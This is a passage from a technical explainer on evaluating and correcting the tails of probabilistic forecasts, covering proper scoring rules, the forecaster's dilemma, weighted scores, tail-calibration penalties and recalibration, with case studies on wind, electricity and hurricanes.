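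The choice of score matters more when developers train on it. Maximum likelihood gives the Gaussian in this example a standard deviation of 1. Minimising the CRPS gives it about 0.88, because the CRPS penalises large errors less severely. The 95% interval then contains only 92.4% of outcomes, and outcomes exceed the 99.9% quantile 8.4 times as often as they should, compared with 5.2 times under maximum likelihood. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* also reports that, in practice, training on the CRPS usually gives narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood.

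Unlike the log score, the CRPS also gives more influence to more uncertain cases, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out. For a correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is 0.56σ, so a day with σ = 100 MW contributes twice as much to the average as a day with σ = 50 MW.

### Why no proper score guarantees detection

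A better score cannot fully solve this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Let G be the true distribution, and let H have a heavier tail, in the sense that H's tail probability divided by G's grows without limit. Write S̄(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G, and assume that these expected scores are finite. Now blend a small share λ of H into G:

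F_λ = λH + (1 − λ)G.

However small λ is, the blend eventually overstates the tail by an unlimited factor. To find what this costs, suppose for a moment that outcomes follow the blend. Its expected score is then a weighted average,

S̄(F_λ, F_λ) = λ S̄(F_λ, H) + (1 − λ) S̄(F_λ, G).

Because the score is proper, the left side is at most S̄(G, F_λ), and S̄(F_λ, H) is at least S̄(H, H). Rearranging gives

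S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S̄(G, H) − S̄(H, H)].

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the cost of issuing the blend shrinks to zero with λ.

Here the forecast's tail is too heavy, but a similar argument covers the more common worry that it is too light. If outcomes follow the blend and the forecaster issues G, the expected loss is at most λ times the same bracket. For example, suppose 999 outcomes in 1,000 come from a standard normal distribution and the other from the scaled Student's t. Outcomes above 5 standard deviations are 3.3 times as frequent as a normal forecast implies, and outcomes above 6 are about 290 times as frequent, but the normal forecast loses less than 0.00005 nats per case.

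Scores remain useful despite the theorem, because under a strictly proper score, where only the true distribution attains the minimum, any particular wrong tail raises the expected score. But the increase can be arbitrarily small, so a near-tie in average score is weak evidence about the tails. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own comparisons.

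Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can reliably reward a forecaster for stating how fast a power-law tail decays. The tail of any blend of two power laws decays at the slower of the two rates. Suppose a score favoured the answer "fast" for the faster-decaying component and "slow" for the other. The expected difference between the two answers' scores changes linearly with the components' shares, so the two answers must tie at some blend, even though only "slow" is correct there. Scores can reliably reward correct forecasts of high quantiles, and of expected shortfall if the forecaster also states the corresponding quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that these are often the quantities users need.

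Allen and colleagues proved that using many scores at once does little to get around the theorem, even though a forecast that nearly ties on one score could fail on another. Suppose a set of proper scores could detect every forecast with a heavier tail than G, each by at least some fixed margin. The inequality above then implies that the bracket grows like 1/λ for some score in the set. So whenever outcomes have a heavier tail than G, the largest loss that the set assigns to G is infinite. Such a set could distinguish correct tails from incorrect ones but could not rank two imperfect forecasts, and ranking forecasts is the main reason for using scores. This is one reason to check tail calibration separately.

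### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases that turned out to be extreme keeps ordinary cases from swamping the average, but it rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and show that it affects full predictive distributions as well as single predicted values. In their example, an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the mean of a perfect forecast. Over all cases, the average CRPS is 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. Among outcomes above 1.64, the extremist gets the better (lower) score, 0.79 compared with 0.96.

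The best way to cheat has a simple formula. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, and g is the true density, the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by issuing the density

w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

Scoring only outcomes above a threshold means setting w to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. In the electricity example, where demand has a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW, an operator judged only on days when demand exceeds 1,100 MW gets the best score by forecasting that demand is certain to exceed 1,100 MW, even though the true chance is 2.3%.

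The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, because extreme outcomes then depend more on chance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Judged only on such days, even a calibrated forecast looks too low. Judging forecasters this way can have serious consequences. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists later won their appeal.

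Lerch and colleagues found the dilemma in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model with changing volatility had a better average log score than a simpler model with constant volatility (0.83 against 1.04). But in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model scored better (1.63 against 2.02). For inflation, scoring only the quarters with the highest outcomes made all four models look better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

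The same choice helps explain why studies disagree about AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with the European Centre's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four models issued single values rather than distributions. The physics-based model tended to do best when the evaluation covered only records that occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. They predicted too few extremes, so most of their penalty came from misses, while the physics-based model predicted more extremes and was penalized mostly for false alarms.

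One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues used splits the squared error at the record level and keeps the upper part. If the forecast is d below the record and the outcome is d above it, the score is d². If the forecast is d above the record and the outcome is d below it, the score is 3d². The score therefore penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss, so it may favour cautious models.

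### Putting the weight inside the score

Two weighted scores avoid the dilemma by applying the weight to values of the forecast distribution as well as to the outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The censored likelihood score is

CSL(F, y) = −(1 − w(y)) log(1 − W) − w(y) log f(y),

where w lies between 0 and 1, and W = ∫ w(z)f(z) dz is the average weight under the forecast. Take w to be 1 above a threshold t and 0 below, so that W is the forecast chance of an exceedance. The censored likelihood score is then −log f(y) for an outcome above t and −log F(t) for any other outcome. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of an extreme lowers F(t) and pays for it on every ordinary day. Berkowitz's tail test from earlier uses the same likelihood.

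Both scores are proper, and both again rank the extremist last. With a threshold of 1.64, the average weighted CRPS is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist, but it is only 0.019 for a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of outcomes. The censored likelihood score separates that forecaster from the perfect one more clearly, giving 0.204 and 0.164 respectively.

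Weighted scores still have three difficulties. The theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb applies to every proper score, including weighted ones. With a hard threshold t, weighted scores ignore the shape of the forecast below t, so training on them alone can leave that shape undetermined. When few outcomes exceed t, the forecast with the lighter tail tends to score better, whether or not it is correct.

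A sample with no exceedances shows the last problem clearly. The censored likelihood score is then −log F(t) for every outcome, so the forecast that gives exceedances the smallest probability gets the lowest, and therefore best, score. For example, suppose 100 outcomes are drawn from the Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, and the threshold is the Gaussian's 99.9% quantile. No outcome exceeds the threshold in 59% of such samples, and in all of those the Gaussian scores better than the correct forecast.

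Lerch and colleagues compared two forecasts in simulations of 100 outcomes with a heavy upper tail. One forecast was normal, and the other was an equal blend of the normal and the true distribution. The blend has the better expected score under the scores they tested, but as the threshold rose, tests based on the two weighted scores favored the blend less often and the normal more often. They conclude that weighted scores have limited benefits for detecting differences between forecasts.

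The ordinary log score did surprisingly well in their comparisons. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why for the case where one of two fixed forecasts is the true distribution. In that case, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate compares the difference between the two total log scores with a suitable cutoff, so the log score does contain the information about the tail. In practice, though, both forecasts are usually wrong in several ways, and a weighted score helps show which is better in the region that matters to the user.

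### Training on a different loss

Developers can also use these scores as training losses. If the model family contains the true distribution and there is plenty of data, every strictly proper score leads to the same fitted distribution. No Gaussian matches heavy-tailed errors exactly, so the choice of loss determines which part of the distribution a Gaussian model fits best.

Baviera and Manzoni (2024), in *Tailoring the Tails*, took the simplest approach, which is to reward wider forecasts. For a Gaussian, their loss is

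CRPS(F, y) − λσ(√2 − 1)/√π,

where λ now sets the size of the reward. They trained a neural network to forecast hourly electricity demand in New England a year ahead, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Training loss | 90% interval contains | 95% interval contains |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Maximum likelihood | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Modified CRPS, λ = 0.10 | 90.7% | 94.7% |
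| Modified CRPS, λ = 0.30 | 95.0% | 97.1% |

The accuracy of the predicted values hardly changed, but the modified loss is no longer proper. If the errors were normal, λ = 0.10 would make the stated standard deviation about 9% too large. The predictive distribution is also still Gaussian. With λ = 0.10, the 90% interval contains slightly too many outcomes and the 95% interval slightly too few. This pattern is usual when errors have heavy tails, so the 99.9% quantile is probably still too low.

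Training on a weighted score changes the fit more selectively. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) proposed using the threshold-weighted CRPS. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) did this for two-day-ahead wind forecasts in the Netherlands in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*. With linear models, forecasts of extremes improved but forecasts of ordinary winds got worse, even after they tuned the weight. Switching between truncated normal, log-normal, generalised extreme value and mixed distributions made no significant difference. But the choice of family mattered a great deal in the rainfall forecasts for central Europe, so a developer has to test it for each outcome.

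Some developers of AI weather models give more weight to errors on intense weather. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) did so for strong radar echoes, which are rare in the training data. Moderate weights improved forecasts of intense storms, and a threefold weight was generally best for radar. Weights that grew too steeply made the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic, so the developers capped them. This is expected from the formula for the best way to cheat, since a model trained on a loss weighted by outcome learns to exaggerate the outcomes with more weight.

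### A penalty for tail miscalibration

Even a proper weighted score doesn't aim directly at calibration. It also rewards forecasts for being informative, and a model can improve its score by becoming more informative while staying miscalibrated. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger, Kwasniok and Allen therefore add a measure of tail miscalibration to the loss:

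loss = average CRPS + γ · TMCB, with TMCB = ∫₀¹ |Q(u) − u| du.

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and Q(u) is the earlier curve that multiplies the occurrence ratio by the u-quantile of the conditional PIT values. TMCB is its average distance from the diagonal, which was 0.38 for the electricity operator. If m outcomes exceed the threshold, O is the occurrence ratio and z₍₁₎ to z₍ₘ₎ are the sorted conditional PIT values, the estimate is

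TMCB ≈ (1/m) Σ |O · z₍ᵢ₎ − i/m|.

The true distribution has a penalty of zero, so the extra term does no harm in principle if the model can represent the truth. Otherwise, fitting the model means trading off the log score against the penalty. An example is a blend of two forecasters from earlier. The first is a variant of the unfocused forecaster, with a flat PIT histogram but the wrong tail. The second is right above the mean and wrong below it. Using the log score alone gives the first forecaster a share of 72%, and the resulting blend is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Adding a tail penalty moves that share towards zero as γ grows, whereas a similar penalty on the ordinary PIT values moves it towards 100%.

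The occurrence ratio is essential. Penalising only the conditional PIT values led the models to make those values more uniform by moving a large amount of probability above the threshold. In this calibration version of the forecaster's dilemma, the models greatly overestimated how often high winds would occur, and every other measure got worse.

### Wind speeds at 124 UK stations

The main test used three-day forecasts of wind speed from the UK Met Office's global ensemble. The models learned to correct them using data from April 2019 to December 2020, and the researchers evaluated the results on data from January 2021 to March 2022. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile of the training data. They compared three classes of model:

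- A linear model outputs a truncated normal distribution, with a location and scale that depend on the ensemble's mean and standard deviation and on the season.
- A small neural network also outputs a truncated normal, but can learn nonlinear relationships and differences between stations.
- A generative network turns random noise into 250 possible wind speeds, so it doesn't assume any family of distributions.

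When the linear model was trained on the CRPS alone, its PIT values were close to uniform, but its upper tail was too light. More flexible models did not solve the problem. The researchers trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random starting values and order of the training data. The 100 truncated-normal networks had nearly equal CRPS and nearly identical PIT plots, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others severely miscalibrated. The 100 generative networks also varied widely, and all were miscalibrated in the tail.

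A developer who trains only one network, or trains several and keeps the one with the best CRPS, therefore leaves tail calibration largely to chance. Measuring tail calibration on separate validation data before choosing among several networks would be an easy precaution.

The researchers then added one of three terms to the loss: the tail penalty, a penalty on ordinary PIT values, or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes on the test data with γ = 5, relative to training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements. For the two kinds of network, the changes are in averages over 100 networks.

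| Model | Term added | CRPS | Weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | PIT penalty | −0.28% | −1.04% | +17% | −10% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Truncated-normal network | PIT penalty | −0.12% | −0.11% | +41% | −59% |
| Truncated-normal network | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
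| Truncated-normal network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | PIT penalty | −0.02% | +0.26% | +15% | +33% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

For the linear model, the tail penalty improved tail calibration by 65% and made overall calibration 187% worse. The researchers caution against comparing these percentages directly. The original model was well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in the tail, so the 65% gain is the larger change in absolute terms. This implies that the original tail error was almost three times the overall error. However, the new forecasts were somewhat too wide for ordinary winds, and their CRPS was nearly 5% worse. A truncated normal has only a location and a scale, so it can hardly gain probability in the upper tail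 without changing elsewhere.

The average truncated-normal network improved by only 2% with the tail penalty, compared with 49% with the weighted CRPS. With the penalty, the networks with the worst tails improved most, while some that were already good got slightly worse. Both the penalty and the weighted CRPS also made the 100 networks much more alike in tail calibration. Overfitting may explain some of the penalty's weakness, because the penalty depends on one summary of all the exceedances in the training data. A flexible network may be able to improve that summary without improving its forecasts of new cases.

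The weighted CRPS looks like the better first choice. It improved tail calibration by 45 to 49% in all three model classes and never worsened the CRPS by more than 0.15%. The tail penalty improved tail calibration more for the linear and generative models, but it worsened the weighted CRPS in every class. Its forecasts of high winds could be more reliable but less accurate, because the penalty does not measure how well a forecast distinguishes windy days from calm ones.

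The penalty is also awkward to use. Networks are normally trained on small batches, but a batch of 2,048 cases would contain only about 50 exceedances of this threshold, too few for a stable estimate. The researchers therefore trained the networks on the CRPS first and then fine-tuned them for 50 steps on the whole training set. Large values of γ also made the linear model's fit somewhat unstable. Developers can instead leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its probabilities afterwards.

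These experiments do not test very rare events. A wind of 12.5 metres per second is only a strong breeze, and the researchers say they had too little data to use much higher thresholds. Two of the three model classes still predict truncated normal distributions, so their upper tails eventually decay as fast as a Gaussian's, whatever loss is used in training. A model that is well calibrated above the 97.5th percentile could still misestimate the probability of a once-in-a-decade storm by a large factor.

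## Correcting the tails of a finished model

An organisation may be unable to retrain a model because it bought the forecasts from someone else, or may not want to disturb a model whose ordinary predictions work well. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities using held-out cases with known outcomes. Standard recalibration does little for rare outcomes, and in 2025 Allen and colleagues wrote that "tail re-calibration methods currently do not exist", largely because forecasters had no good tools to evaluate the results. Two papers from 2026 offer methods aimed at this gap.

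### Quantile recalibration

Suppose only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their forecasts' 95% quantiles. A simple correction is to treat that quantile as the 80% quantile in future. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, apply this idea at every level:

1. Compute the PIT value of each case in a calibration set.
2. For each of these values p, find the share of PIT values at or below p.
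3. Fit a non-decreasing function R to these pairs.
4. In every new forecast, replace F(y) with R(F(y)).

The recommended method for step 3 is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the data. The shares already rise with p, so the fitted function reproduces them.

Suppose ten calibration cases have PIT values of 0.04, 0.09, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60, 0.77, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The next electricity forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW.

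| Demand | F | Original chance of exceeding it | PIT values at or below F | Recalibrated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 0.50 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 1,064 MW | 0.90 | 10% | 8 of 10 | 20% |
| 1,094 MW | 0.97 | 3% | 9 of 10 | 10% |
| 1,116 MW | 0.99 | 1% | 10 of 10 | 0% |

Recalibration doubles the predicted chance of demand above 1,064 MW, which is reasonable given how many high PIT values there were. But it gives demand above 1,116 MW zero probability, only because none of the ten cases was that extreme.

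With unlimited data, R(p) would equal the true probability of a PIT value at or below p, and the recalibrated PIT values would be exactly uniform, which is the method's standard for calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets. It reduced calibration error on all eight for a neural network and on six for a Bayesian linear regression. But their calibration plots compare stated and observed frequencies in steps of 10%, so they cannot reveal an error at the 99.9% quantile.

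### Why the tails stay wrong

The calibration set contains very few extreme outcomes. Suppose Gaussian forecasts have the right mean and variance but the errors follow the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. Among 1,000 calibration cases, about five outcomes should exceed the forecast's 99.9% quantile, and the actual number will be between 2 and 9 in about 93% of samples. The recalibrated chance of exceeding that quantile could therefore be from 0.2% to 0.9%, while the true chance is 0.52%. Any value in that range is still closer to the truth than the original forecast's 0.1%.

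Beyond the largest calibration PIT value there is nothing to count. An analyst can avoid a probability of zero by dividing the counts by n + 1 instead of n, then drawing a straight line from the last point to (1, 1). If the largest PIT value is u, then for any F above u,

1 − R(F) = k(1 − F), with k = 1/((n + 1)(1 − u)).

The new tail is the old Gaussian tail multiplied by a constant, k. In the same example, the largest of 1,000 z-scores would typically be about 5, which makes k about 3,500.

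| Demand | Standard deviations above the mean | Original chance of more | Recalibrated chance | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 MW | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,300 MW | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1,350 MW | 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 7,200 |

The recalibrated forecast understates the risk by a factor of about 80 at one standard deviation beyond the data and about 31,000 at two, because recalibration multiplies by a constant while the error grows like exp(z²/2).

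R is also the same for every case, a problem that more data would not solve. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distribution Calibration for Regression* that such a map makes quantiles right only on average over all predictions. For example, the unfocused forecaster from earlier has exactly uniform PIT values, so the correct R leaves its forecasts unchanged, and they still overstate the chance of exceeding a high fixed threshold. Another example is the model that predicts a standard deviation of 1 every day, when the true variance is 0.36 on half of all days and 1.64 on the rest. A perfect R moves its 99.9% quantile to 3.69, which outcomes exceed 0.2% of the time on the noisy days and practically never on the quiet ones.

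A map can also make the forecast worse. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) shows that the expected improvement in the log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT values from a uniform distribution minus their divergence from the distribution that the map implies. In the Student's t example, the best possible improvement is only about 0.05 nats, so a map that fits the PIT values slightly badly can easily worsen the score.

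### What a smooth map does to a Gaussian tail

Developers with little calibration data often replace the step-by-step R with a smooth formula that has two or three parameters. Song and colleagues use the Beta calibration map,

R(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c) · (1 − u)^b / u^a).

Another choice is the distribution function of the Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1:

R(u) = 1 − (1 − u^a)^b.

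In both, a and b are positive, and setting them to 1 (with c = 0) leaves the forecast unchanged.

Let p = 1 − u be the forecast chance of a higher outcome. As p approaches zero, both formulas map it to approximately K·p^b, where K is a constant. A Gaussian tail probability is roughly exp(−z²/2) divided by z√(2π), so raising it to the power b gives exp(−bz²/2) times a factor that changes much more slowly. This is the tail of a normal curve with 1/√b times the original standard deviation. The lower tail behaves the same way, with a replacing b. Both formulas can therefore give the two tails different widths, which helps with skewness, but each tail still decays like a Gaussian.

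A power-law tail would need a very different map. Far out, z is approximately √(2 ln(1/p)), so a true chance of c₀/z^α, with c₀ constant, is

c₀ · (2 ln(1/p))^(−α/2).

When the Gaussian chance p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/p) only doubles. With α = 5, the true chance falls by a factor of less than 6, whereas p^b falls by a factor of a thousand even with b = 0.5.

For instance, an analyst could use the Beta calibration map with c = 0 and a = b = 0.53, which corrects the 99.9% quantile for the Student's t errors. The recalibrated forecast would then put the chance of an error above 7.5 standard deviations at about 1 in 16 million, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The map would also worsen calibration in the middle of the distribution, because the Gaussian's central 50% interval, which contains 58% of outcomes, would be relabelled as a 29% interval.

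Fitting the map to all the data would not lead to these values either. If the analyst fits a Beta distribution to the PIT values by maximum likelihood and uses its distribution function as R, both parameters are about 1.02. The resulting correction is tiny and makes the tails slightly lighter, because most PIT values come from the middle of the distribution, where the Gaussian is a little too wide.

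The same maps are more useful on a forecast that already has a power-law tail. Raising c₀/z^ν to the power b makes the tail decay as z^(−bν), so b = 0.8 makes a Student's t tail with 5 degrees of freedom decay as if it had 4. An analyst who expects very large errors should change the distribution before recalibrating, or attach a separately fitted generalised Pareto tail.

### Recalibrating each range of outcomes

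Wessel and Allen propose a more direct correction, outcome-conditional recalibration. The user divides the possible outcomes into intervals, such as demand below and above 1,100 MW, and corrects two things in each. To correct the sizes, the method applies quantile recalibration to the conditional PIT values of the outcomes in that interval. To correct the frequencies, it gives each interval g a positive constant c_g and changes the interval's forecast probability Δ_g to

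m_g = c_g Δ_g / Σ c_j Δ_j.

The sum over all intervals keeps the total probability at 1. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the constants until, for each interval g, the average of m_g over the calibration cases equals the share of outcomes that fell in that interval. The new forecast joins the recalibrated pieces end to end.

For example, the electricity operator's 500 forecasts from earlier implied an expected 7.03 days above 1,100 MW, but 10 occurred. Multiplying the odds of exceeding that level by 1.48 in every forecast raises the expected number to 10.

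| Forecast mean | Original chance above 1,100 MW | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | 0.135% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 MW | 2.28% | 3.3% |
| 1,050 MW | 15.9% | 21.8% |

The method then corrects for size. With a forecast mean of 1,000 MW, demand of 1,112 MW has a conditional PIT value of 0.45. Only three of the ten observed PIT values were that low, so the method changes 0.45 to 0.3. The chance of demand above 1,112 MW rises from 1.3% to 0.7 × 3.3%, or 2.3%.

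At 1,171 MW, the most extreme of the ten exceedances relative to its forecast, the conditional share reaches 1. Taken literally, the formula assigns zero probability to any higher value. Outcome-conditional recalibration concentrates on the tail, but it has no data beyond the same point as ordinary recalibration and needs a fitted tail from there.

The training penalty in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* encourages tail calibration but does not guarantee it. Outcome-conditional recalibration guarantees it for the chosen intervals on the calibration data, but only testing can show whether the calibration holds on new cases.

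Wessel and Allen tested outcome-conditional recalibration on ten public datasets of 768 to 45,730 cases, using a Bayesian linear regression and a neural network. They split the outcomes into five intervals with equal numbers of cases. The comparison included ordinary quantile recalibration and the method of *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), which trains a neural network to adapt the correction to each forecast. Outcome-conditional recalibration had the smallest error within the intervals in all 20 combinations of dataset and model, while ordinary recalibration left large errors within them. Outcome-conditional recalibration was slightly worse than ordinary recalibration over all outcomes combined, but applying ordinary recalibration after it removed that disadvantage.

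Each of these intervals contains a fifth of the outcomes, so they are not extreme. Wessel and Allen also checked the corrected linear-regression forecasts on other intervals, including a set that divides the outcomes at their 50%, 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between stated and observed shares at ten levels, averaged over intervals and datasets.

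| Correction | Error on five equal intervals | Error on intervals focused on the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.252 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.178 | 0.226 |
| Neural network adapted to each forecast | 0.021 | 0.119 |
| Outcome-conditional, five intervals | 0.009 | 0.155 |
| Outcome-conditional, twenty intervals | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| Outcome-conditional, repeated on the worst interval ten times | 0.014 | 0.123 |

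Some of this error is sampling noise. With n test outcomes in an interval, even a perfect forecast would have an average error of 1.65/n, or roughly 0.01 for the equal intervals and 0.06 for the tail-focused ones. The method therefore does about as well as possible on the intervals it was fitted to, but much worse in the upper tail, where the neural network does better. Users who care about a particular range should make it one of the intervals.

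### Negative electricity prices

Wessel and Allen did this for German electricity prices. Their Johnson's SU model, described earlier, had exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall. They treated negative prices as one interval and divided the other prices into four equal groups. Every week they refitted the correction to the model's forecasts from the previous 182 days.

The figure caption defines the occurrence ratio as expected over realised events, the inverse of Allen and colleagues' definition. The table shows the results converted to observed over expected.

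| Correction | CRPS (euros per megawatt-hour) | Error over all prices | Error for negative prices | Occurrence ratio for negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 1.06 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 1.03 |
| Neural network adapted to each forecast | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 0.88 |
| Outcome-conditional | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 0.95 |
| Outcome-conditional, then quantile | 2.71 | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 0.96 |

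Outcome-conditional recalibration cut the error for negative prices by 92%. The typical gap between a stated and an observed share fell from about 8 percentage points to 2. Ordinary recalibration had almost nothing to correct, because the PIT values over all prices were already uniform. It slightly increased the error for negative prices, and the neural-network correction, which did well on the benchmarks, doubled it.

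The correction hardly improved forecasts of how often prices would be negative. The original forecasts understated the frequency by about 6%, and the corrected ones overstated it by about 5%. This is probably because the frequency was changing, from 1.4% of hours in 2015 to 3.4% in 2020, while the correction always used data from the previous six months.

The CRPS became about 2% worse. For someone who plans around negative prices, that seems a small loss in accuracy compared with the improvement, but a trader who mainly needs accurate forecasts of ordinary prices might prefer the original model. Reliability at extreme negative prices also remains uncertain, because a 182-day window contains only about 83 negative hours at the average rate, and many of them are likely to come from the same few windy or sunny days.

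### Corrections that vary with the inputs

An outcome-conditional correction uses the same maps for all cases, so it can still be wrong for a recognisable group, such as noisy days. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, let the map depend on the inputs. For inputs x, define

G(u | x) = the probability that the PIT value is at or below u, given x.

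If F is the model's forecast, the true distribution is exactly G(F(y | x) | x), so estimating G corrects the whole forecast. A plot of G(u | x) against u follows the diagonal when the forecast is right for input x, and the shape of any departure shows whether the forecast is biased, too wide, too narrow or skewed.

Estimating G without assumptions requires many calibration cases that are close to x and in the tail. Cucuzzella and colleagues instead assume that G is a Kumaraswamy distribution whose parameters a and b change with x. A regression method or neural network learns how they change. When a = 1, the correction raises each exceedance probability to the power b. With b = 0.8, a stated chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 250, and a stated 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 1,600.

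Cases from the middle of the distribution now help determine the tail, which makes the estimate much more stable. Cucuzzella and colleagues prove that the method can estimate far smaller probabilities than counting nearby cases can. Their proof requires the Kumaraswamy formula to match the true tail with small relative error, and a Gaussian forecast of errors with a power-law tail fails this condition, as explained above. The method can correct for heavy tails that arise because the model wrongly holds the variance constant, since it can learn a different width for each set of inputs. If the errors are still heavy-tailed once the inputs are known, the far tail of the corrected forecast will remain too light.

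They first tested the method on simulated data with two inputs. The outcomes followed a Gumbel distribution whose location and scale depended on the inputs, while the original forecast was a normal distribution with the correct mean but a standard deviation fixed at 1. They compared the Kumaraswamy map with a fully flexible one, using 25 simulated calibration sets at each of four sizes, from 25 to 100 cases. The Kumaraswamy map had the smaller error, especially with the fewest cases and in the upper 5% of the distribution. It cannot exactly correct the forecast for Gumbel outcomes, so a flexible map should overtake it with enough data. The upper 5% is a mild definition of a tail, and 100 cases are too few to verify a probability close to 1 in 1,000.

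### Hurricane intensity

The main application is to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of Atlantic storm strength. The original uncertainty model is a normal curve around the official forecast, with the same standard deviation for every storm, taken from ten years of past errors. A single standard deviation probably doesn't suit all storms, since some gain or lose more than 30 knots of wind speed in a day.

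Cucuzzella and colleagues fitted the correction to storms from 2000 to 2015 and tested it on storms from 2016 to 2022. A neural network computed a and b from the storm's intensity and 13 other predictors, including wind shear, humidity and distance to land, at three times over the previous 12 hours. The results below are in knots, and lower scores are better.

| Test cases | Forecasts (storms) | CRPS before | CRPS after | Upper-tail score before | Upper-tail score after |
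|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,274 (95) | 6.72 | 6.65 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Tropical storms | 664 (91) | 5.67 | 5.66 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Category 1–2 hurricanes | 221 (44) | 7.69 | 7.62 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Category 3–5 hurricanes | 161 (21) | 7.72 | 7.58 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Rapid strengthening | 120 (28) | 11.20 | 11.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Rapid weakening | 30 (13) | 8.30 | 8.17 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The CRPS improved in every group, but only by 0.2 to 1.8%. The typical error of the mean forecast barely changed, from 12.11 to 12.05 knots. A fully flexible map made it 7% worse, so the simpler formula helped avoid overfitting. The tables give no margins of error, and forecasts for the same storm are far from independent, so an overall gain of 1% could be partly luck.

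The upper-tail score improved by 18% overall, but this is harder to interpret. The score is a threshold-weighted CRPS that covers only values above the 95th percentile of the forecast errors. Cucuzzella and colleagues describe measuring intensity relative to the storm's observed intensity, which would make the observed outcome always zero. If the 95th percentile is positive, as it almost certainly is, no outcome ever lies above the threshold. The score then improves whenever a forecast gives less probability to winds far stronger than those that occurred, and a forecast that always predicted very weak storms would get a perfect score. This would explain why the score is highest for rapid weakening, when official forecasts tend to be too high.

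The improvement therefore suggests that the correction reduced large overestimates. Large underestimates are more dangerous for coastal residents, and occurrence ratios for fixed wind speeds would better test whether the correction reduced them. Evaluating only storms that strengthened rapidly wouldn't answer this question, because selecting storms by their outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

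The method is still useful for diagnosis. It identified weather patterns in which the official uncertainty was biased and too wide, such as a 2019 tropical storm with strong upper-level winds and dry air. Forecasters can judge whether the suggested correction makes physical sense. Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that a correction can worsen the original forecast if the calibration data lack important predictors.

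### Splitting the data and checking again

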